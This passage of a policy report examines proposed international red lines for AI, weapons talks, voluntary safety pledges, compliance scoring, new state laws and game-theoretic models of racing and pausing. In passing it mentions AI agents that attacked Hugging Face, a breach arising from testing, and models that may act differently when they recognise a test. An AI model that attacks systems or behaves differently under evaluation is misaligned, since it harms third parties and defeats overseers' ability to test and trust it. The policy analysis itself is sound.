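The nuclear clause looks closest to ready, because a government at least knows how its own launch procedure works. For superintelligence, negotiators would have to set a limit on something nobody has built, and the consequences of setting it in the wrong place could be very serious.

### What the Security Council heard in September 2026

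Three of the people who briefed the Security Council on 23 September proposed international rules relevant to red lines. ABC News reported that Sam Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Judging by Xinhua's account, the proposals that followed differed considerably in scope. The table also includes the response of Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

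| Who | What they would forbid or restrict | What else they want | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | No specific ban in Xinhua's account | A shared definition of AI incidents, joint reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Governments, together |
| Amodei | Using AI to develop biological weapons | Ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; common tests; notice of serious incidents | All countries |
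| Altman | Building a system without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep it safe | Common standards, fast incident reports and secure warning channels | Companies for the restriction, governments for the rest |
| Aguirre | Unlicensed development or release; any work on the most dangerous capabilities | Liability for companies, criminal liability for executives, and exclusion from markets | Every country, in its own law |

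Amodei's ban is the narrowest. He offered it as an example of a rule every country could support, and he is probably right, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means. The ban alone would therefore add little for those states. His proposal for assessing models would add more, since the convention has no inspectors and its drafters in the early 1970s weren't thinking about software that can teach biology.

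Altman's condition is much broader, and taken literally it would limit development. But he addressed it to companies, and the reports don't mention a law, a regulator or a test for what counts as "strong evidence". OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it is unclear which of the company's current systems would meet the condition.

Aguirre asks for the most, and he wants every country to act immediately rather than wait for a treaty. The threat he proposes, to shut companies out of a market, could work for a large economy with no frontier developer of its own. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Under his licensing rules, companies would have to "guarantee" that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it. The UN's scientific panel has found that no such guarantee exists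 for AI agents, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop most frontier development. Aguirre might well accept that result, but Altman and Amodei presumably would not.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have negotiated about military AI for much longer, and have found it hard to turn a popular principle into law. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus.

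The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

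Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, traces how the wording changed over the last days of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At two in the morning, Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

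The result is a mandate for an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the instrument is binding, and any one of them can block that decision. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

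According to the American account, Trump and Xi agreed two days before the conference ended that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump's government was apparently willing to state the principle but not to start negotiating a law based on it.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which deals with all military uses of AI and produces only voluntary texts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compares who endorsed each text. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives the latest total of endorsers.

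| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 countries, up from 35 at the summit | No | No |

Every G7 member except the United States endorsed the 2026 text, as did Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia, India, Israel and Brazil are not on the Spanish list. The text has 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage testing, training and clear chains of command. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

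An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the drafters left it out. RSIS was not surprised, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Those states included the United States and China, which had jointly affirmed human control over nuclear weapons a year earlier. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, but the votes suggest that states would resist making even the easiest red line binding.

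### When the Pentagon rejected a company's red lines

Anthropic had its own red lines for military customers. It had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next and quotes the appeal judges at length.

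In January 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and the company refused. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

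The government worried that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. A Pentagon memorandum cited the company's ability to change the model's safeguards. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander who relies on a model does need to know that it will work.

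The courts have split so far. The California court set aside one designation in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under that law. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

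The dispute supports the case for binding rules better than any summit text does. Anthropic kept its promise, and the government responded by trying to remove the company from its supply chain. A competitor could still accept the contract, although more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. Hegseth asked for all *lawful* uses, so a law against fully autonomous weapons would have excluded them from the contract without leaving the decision to a supplier. Those who think elected governments should make such decisions have a good point, and a treaty or an act of Congress would leave the decision to those governments.

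### Are the terms too vague to enforce?

Critics of red lines doubt that a court or an inspector could apply phrases such as "meaningful human control". A vague prohibition can be worse than none if honest states read it strictly and others read it loosely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals for every purpose except those it permits, and its annex lists particular chemicals so that inspectors know where to start. An AI treaty could similarly combine a general ban with a list of tests. Developers have already defined some thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes a level of hacking ability at which the company would halt development until it had adequate safeguards.

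Bengio, Yao and other scientists would also put the burden of proof on the developer. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they suggest that developers use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that a system will not cross a line. This avoids the need to prove that a model is dangerous, but somebody must still decide how much testing is enough. This approach seems workable for biological weapons, where experts can list the dangerous steps and test whether a model helps with them. It works less well for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

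### Could a treaty freeze the wrong rule?

AI changes faster than treaties do. If governments had banned models above a certain level of computing power in 2023, the ban might now restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that need less. A mistaken ban on development could also delay safety research or, as the American government argues, medicines.

Treaties can set out a principle and leave the details open to change. After a Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took less than two years to add that family of chemicals to its lists, without negotiating a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. An AI treaty could let an expert body update its details in a similar way,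 though the US government would probably see that as part of the drift towards global governance it fears.

The risk of locking in a bad rule also varies widely between red lines. It is hard to imagine regretting a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A ban on self-improving AI is much riskier, so it would need a review date and a clear way to lift it.

### Armed forces and the price of exemptions

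The result in Geneva leaves little doubt that the most powerful states resist binding limits on their weapons. Løvold thinks willing states must now go outside the convention, as they did for landmines. They could agree on a strong text that way, but it would not bind the United States or Russia.

Another answer is to leave armed forces out and regulate everyone else. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows what this can involve. It is a binding treaty, and the United States signed it under President Biden, but it has wide exemptions:

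- National defence is entirely outside its scope.
- Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention doesn't ban any use of AI either. Members only have to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Despite its generous exemptions, only the EU has ratified it.

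The exemption for research is probably more damaging to AI safety than the one for defence. Both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face arose from research and testing at OpenAI, a private company. A treaty that exempted defence could still cover such incidents, but only if it applied to what private developers do before they release a model.

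## Do voluntary commitments change what governments and companies do?

Advocates of binding red lines expect voluntary promises to give way once they become burdensome to keep. Supporters of the G7 reply that its members do most of what they promise, and Kirton supports this with a compliance rate. Researchers have graded G7 governments every year since 1996 and more recently began grading AI companies. This provides a fair amount of evidence, but much of it measures something narrower than readers might assume from the headline numbers.

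### How Toronto grades the summits

The G7 Research Group and its sister group for the G20 rely on volunteers, including students. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out their rules and defines a commitment as a public statement of future intent that the leaders make together and that is precise enough to measure. Analysts look closely at the verbs, counting "pledge" but not "welcome" and judging "support" by its context. A promise to continue existing policy also counts.

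A summit produces far more commitments than volunteers can check. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, the group graded 20 of the 148 it had found. Selectors mainly look for importance and balance, but they may also prefer promises that governments can act on within a year and that leave a public trail. Analysts then search public sources and give each member one of three marks:

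- **+1** for full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for no compliance, for acting against the commitment, or when a thorough search finds no evidence either way

The groups convert an average mark S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). A score of 50 percent can therefore mean that every member has started but none has finished.

The table also includes scores for two earlier summits, from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025).

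| Summit | All graded commitments | AI and digital commitments |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Apulia, June 2024 | 92% (20 commitments) | AI in the world of work, 94%; digital divides, 94% |
| G20 Rio de Janeiro, November 2024 | 70% (13 commitments) | Transparency of digital platforms, 79%; none on AI |
| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | 80% (20 commitments) | AI for small firms, 88%; AI in energy systems, 88%; digital divides, 94% |

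Governments did slightly better on these AI and digital promises than on the rest, but slightly worse over a longer period. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 such commitments by G7 leaders, 70 of them in 2025. The group has graded 22 of these, with an average of 74 percent, against 78 percent for all subjects. The gap may not mean much, because the 74 percent is hard to reconcile with Scott's yearly figures, which go no lower than 72 percent and exceed 90 in several years.

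None of the AI commitments in the table is about severe risk. The leaders at Kananaskis largely avoided the governance of frontier models, as Tech Policy Press complained at the time, so the graders had little on that subject to check. The scores show how governments treat promises to spread AI, and governments may treat a promise to restrain it differently.

### One promise from start to finish

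In Apulia, the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI a technology that "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" for workers. Rudolph and MacKellar define nearly every word of this commitment, using a dictionary for several, and then set a standard for scoring each member. A member earns +1 for at least four "strong" actions, such as paying for research or retraining workers. It gets 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones, such as attending a meeting or making a supportive statement. A member gets −1 if it does less than that, or if it promotes AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness.

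Canada's entry lists more than twenty actions over nine months. Some fit the promise well, such as a fund of up to 300 million Canadian dollars to help smaller firms pay for computing power. Others have little obvious connection with equal opportunity, such as a meeting with Indonesia's president and an investment in a telecoms project by Ericsson. Canada received +1, as did six other members. France received 0, on evidence that included an AI training module for finance ministry staff and a reaffirmation of the goal at a meeting of labour ministers. The average was therefore +0.875, or 94 percent when the scale of −1 to +1 is converted to percentages.

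The analysts did not have to ask whether people's chances at work had become more equal, or show that the promise caused the actions. Canada's list, for example, includes the launch of its AI safety institute, funded by the 2024 budget. The government presented that budget in April, two months before the leaders met in Apulia.

In its manual, the Global Governance Program asks for new or altered effort after a summit, but it also allows a government to comply by chance, because "strict causality" is not required. Governments take a similar approach when they report their own progress. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), presents members' "existing and planned" investments as in line with what the leaders promised at Kananaskis.

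### Easy promises and high scores

One worry about voluntary commitments is that vague ones are easy to keep. At Rio the G20 leaders promised to emphasise the transparency of digital platforms and to work with the platforms on it. A government could earn full marks by contributing usefully to meetings with both the platforms and other interested groups. China received +1, a score that reflects the vagueness of the promise more than the transparency of Chinese platforms.

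The next G20 summit, in Johannesburg, was not much more demanding. The G20 Research Group (2025) judged 70 percent of its 195 commitments weak and unambitious, because leaders had mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. It also found that very few of the commitments require anyone to monitor or report on progress. In the book on the Évian summit, Dobson finds that high compliance with G7 development promises consistently came from cheap actions within the leaders' direct control.

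Vagueness doesn't fully explain compliance, though. On energy, Kokotsis reports higher compliance with strongly worded G7 commitments (86 percent) than with weakly worded ones (81 percent). The best counterexample comes from Apulia, where the leaders promised to lend Ukraine about $50 billion by the end of the year. Every member received full marks for compliance, although it helped that the proceeds of frozen Russian assets were to repay the loans.

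Specific promises can also fail. At Kananaskis the leaders said they would draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. Members scored 31 percent on that promise, the lowest result of that round, while "our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" scored 81 percent. Failure is much easier to see when a promise is precise, though precision probably doesn't make the promise harder to keep.

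The scores do reflect real changes of policy. The American score for the Apulia commitments was 95 percent in December 2024, under President Biden, and 75 percent by the following May, under President Trump. The American score for the commitments Biden made in Rio was 27 percent, the lowest in the G20. Leaders evidently do little to keep a predecessor's commitments when they disagree with them, which matters for AI because Biden signed so many of the early safety texts.

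### The thresholds that ministers promised

The Toronto reports cover the G7 and the G20 but not the AI summits, so they omit the clearest test of a government promise on AI safety. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers aimed to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds that summer, and in November Britain's AI Safety Institute helped to run a conference in California on companies' safety frameworks. Several governments could have earned a respectable mark for this kind of activity under a standard like the one for AI at work. But this promise was meant to produce a numerical threshold that everybody would use, and the governments never agreed on one.

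California has since set numerical thresholds in its law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is a cruder measure than the capability thresholds the ministers had in mind, and it applies only within California's jurisdiction. But the legislators had to agree on a definition because the law would not have worked without one, whereas the ministers faced no such pressure.

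### Who published a safety framework

The companies' promise in Seoul was better designed because it made each company responsible for publishing its own safety framework by the Paris summit. Twenty companies had signed by the time of that summit. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

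Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so the promise can't explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just before the leaders met in Paris. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same fortnight without the summit deadline. Their timing is some of the best evidence in the record that a voluntary commitment on AI had an effect.

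xAI met the deadline only in form. Its document was a draft that applied to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. The final version came out in August 2025, more than three months after that second deadline and a month after xAI had released a new leading model, Grok 4.

Other signatories did worse. More than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) and Mistral publish a full framework. The frameworks had been due by the next summit, which Mistral's home government hosted, and neither company was penalized for missing the deadline.

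Publishing a framework is also little evidence that the framework is good. Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will score low against industries with decades of practice. Their more serious complaint is that the frameworks are worded too vaguely for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

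### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, but the first version contained little about safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

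Both sides had a case. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be open about how they carry them out, but the text doesn't specify how soon after a release a safety report must come out. Google had also published its framework well before the deadline for doing so. But a report that arrives after millions of people have started using a model is too late to help anyone decide whether it was safe to release, and "experimental" is a weak excuse when the public already has access. A deadline for such reports in the commitments would have settled the argument.

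### Grading the White House pledges

Before the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration had obtained eight promises from AI companies, most of them American, on subjects including red-team testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough study of any voluntary AI pledge so far.

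The research team split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered each question separately for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. A "no" means the team found no adequate public evidence, so a company that did the work without publishing evidence of it would lose marks.

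The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The results for individual promises are more revealing than the totals:

| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| To report what their models can do | All 16 companies |
| To join a forum for sharing information | All 16, through a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
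| To test for every risk on the White House's list | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| To share information with governments | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| To reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34 percent; eight companies scored zero |
| To protect model weights from theft | Average of 17 percent; eleven companies scored zero |

(For the last of these, the paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

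The companies did best on commitments that already served their interests, such as describing what their products can do, which also advertises them. Joining a consortium is easy, and the researchers did not assume that members share anything useful there. Some of the poor results are unfair, since a few of the companies barely develop models and have few weights to protect, and any company has good reason to keep its security measures private. But at least one company met each of the three security requirements without apparent harm, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

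Cause and effect are again hard to separate. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Signing two months earlier is very unlikely to explain that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better. The White House had approached the most likely candidates first.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

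The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers a broader range of conduct. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public material and a survey of the companies. Their evidence runs up to 3 June 2026, before either of the incidents with OpenAI's agents. The table shows some of their grades alongside who signed in Seoul.

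| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | F |
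| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | F |

No company got above D+ for "existential safety", which here means, roughly, whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable systems. The reviewers called the existing efforts "entirely inadequate". Over half a year, one company's overall grade rose and four fell.

The grades do not clearly show that signing the Seoul commitments makes a company more careful. Alibaba, which did not sign, got the same overall grade as Z.ai, which did, and finished above xAI and Mistral. The four best companies all signed, but three of them had safety frameworks before the commitments existed. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the two that did not sign are both Chinese. The Future of Life Institute attributes whatever credit the Chinese firms get for safety frameworks largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative.

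The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can control it, and it chose the panel. A reviewer who thinks the whole project is reckless will naturally give low grades for existential safety. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades themselves, partly because Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking with a very different method.

### The promise to stop

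The most demanding promise in the Seoul text was not to develop or deploy a model if a company could not keep its risks below the threshold. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute asks Anthropic to reverse the changes it made in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

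The companies' argument for such a condition has some merit. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, they will still build the dangerous model, and the careful developer will have less money and influence to make it safer. But the Seoul promise contains no exception for competition. A company that continues because its rivals do can keep to the letter of the promise only by redefining the threshold, for instance as the extra risk that its model adds to what rivals have already released.

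The companies mostly wrote the documents they had promised, but four of the leading ones then loosened the part that might have forced them to give up a product. Advocates of red lines had predicted this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### From pledge to law

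Regulation is beginning to replace voluntary commitments. In 2023 the companies told the White House that they would follow their pledges until regulation on the same issues took effect, and some of that regulation is now in force. Legislators in three places have attached legal consequences to safety frameworks.

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that offers one way to comply and includes a written framework much like the one from Seoul. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

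Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in December 2025. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

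The laws seem to have had some effect before anyone enforced them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

Like the pledges, the laws also let companies weaken their own commitments. In California, a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The legal risk gives developers a reason to promise less. This may have contributed to the loosening of pause pledges, although competition is enough to explain it. The reporting duty has gaps too. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and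 catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal might not have qualified.

Even so, the laws would probably not exist in this form without the pledges. Legislators could point out that leading companies already published the required document, which made it hard for those companies to call the requirement impossible. The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that governments can use them as a draft for legislation.

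Government testing bodies have a similar history. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Canada launched its own a year later. Britain already had a frontier AI taskforce that it could turn into an institute, so the summit probably affected the timing and publicity more than the decision. But the American institute made it much easier for companies to keep their promise to share information with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to their models, and without those agreements no company would have passed Wang's test on information sharing. Both the British and American institutes survived changes of government, but were renamed in 2025 without the word "safety".

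### Which promises held, and how to find out why

Companies tended to keep promises that were specific, easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check, such as publishing a framework by a certain date. They did badly on promises nobody could see them keep, such as guarding model weights. They also revised the promise to stop, and did so before any of them had publicly acted on it. The pattern for governments is less clear. The loans to Ukraine show that governments can keep an expensive promise when they want the result, know who has to act and have a way to pay. Nobody was clearly responsible for the thresholds, and it isn't obvious that many ministers badly wanted them.

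None of this shows how much the promises themselves changed what governments and companies did. Careful companies are more likely to sign, governments promise what they have already budgeted for, and a company under public pressure might have published a framework without any summit. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done about each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken without it. This would help, but companies can't be relied on to describe their own motives impartially.

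A better study would compare companies that signed with similar ones that didn't, before and after the signature. The Paris Call of November 2026 offers a chance to do this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, Google and Meta did not, and all five must obey the same laws in California and the EU. Researchers could choose a dozen practices in advance, such as how many days before a release outside testers get access and whether staff can shut down a model during training. Auditors with access to internal records would date each change, without telling the graders which company made it. They would also record every time a model came close to a threshold and what the company did next, because a pledge to stop matters only in those cases.

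Five companies would still be a small sample, and those that signed may have been planning changes anyway. The internal records might show whether they were. The study would also have to start soon, because once the signatories begin to change their practices, it will be much harder to establish what they were doing before.

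## Would rivals keep a shared limit?

Several leading AI companies now say they will pause only if their competitors do. Governments also worry that their rivals would continue if they paused, and no court can force a great power to honor an agreement. A shared limit on frontier AI, such as a cap on training or a temporary halt, will last only if each side prefers keeping it to cheating.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

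Two games from game theory describe this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who runs after a hare spoils the hunt for the rest. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so he leaves only if he expects the others to leave.

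The table shows illustrative payoffs for one side. The rival's payoffs are the same, and the two games differ in a single number.

| What one side does | Rival keeps the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth 4 if the winner gets a great prize, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but only 2 if the winner may well lose control of what it has built, which makes it a stag hunt. Suppose one side thinks the rival will keep the limit with probability q. In the stag hunt it expects 3q from keeping the limit and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should keep the limit if q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma racing is better by 1 whatever q is. Diplomats therefore mainly need to reassure each side about the other in a stag hunt, but they need a way to catch and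 punish cheats in a prisoner's dilemma.

Scholars disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma and defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because that formula has no term for disaster, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. This result follows almost directly from how the paper defines security.

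*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Its example is a US government that sees a 20 percent chance of China building superintelligence if America does not, and that considers a loss of control as bad as a decisive Chinese military advantage. Leaving aside the rewards of winning, this government should race only if its own project carries less than a 20 percent risk of disaster.

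Which game applies therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won suggests that Washington still sees something like a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much detection is enough?

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a limit can hold if cheating is risky enough. In another illustrative example, each side gets 3 if both keep the limit. A side that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and 0 if the rival finds out. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) on average. Keeping the limit is better when 4(1 − p) is below 3, which means p must be above 0.25. If the payoff for undetected cheating rises to 10, p must be above 0.7.

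The probability of detection, p, needed to sustain the limit also depends on the penalty. If detection only restarts the race, and the race is worth 1 to each side, p must exceed one third for the smaller prize and about 0.78 for the larger one.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds a fuller version of this game, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. In his example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance, because a country that gets caught falls back into a race that leaves it worse off. But a reckless government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, catching nine cheats out of ten would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example.

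His main finding is that such an agreement weakens with age. Computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years it would need less than six. With less warning, the countries need more monitoring, and in the example the agreement stops being worth the monitoring after about 19 months. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last about 11 months. A limit on building data centres might therefore help a pause last longer.

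Gan took many of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose others himself, so the dates are not forecasts, and the numbers are less believable than the mechanism.

Negotiators can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. The most stable agreement is the one that raises that chance least.

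### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- **n**, the number of teams
- **c**, a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ
- **μ**, how much skill matters compared with taking risks
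- **s**, the precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety)
- **e**, enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would win 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

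The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, where the widest possible gap in skill counts as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Having more teams is safer only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

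Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' progress. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take fewer precautions. This is a limited argument against inspections, because the teams have no agreement to protect. They choose their precautions once and can't respond when somebody cheats.

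### Models in which stopping pays

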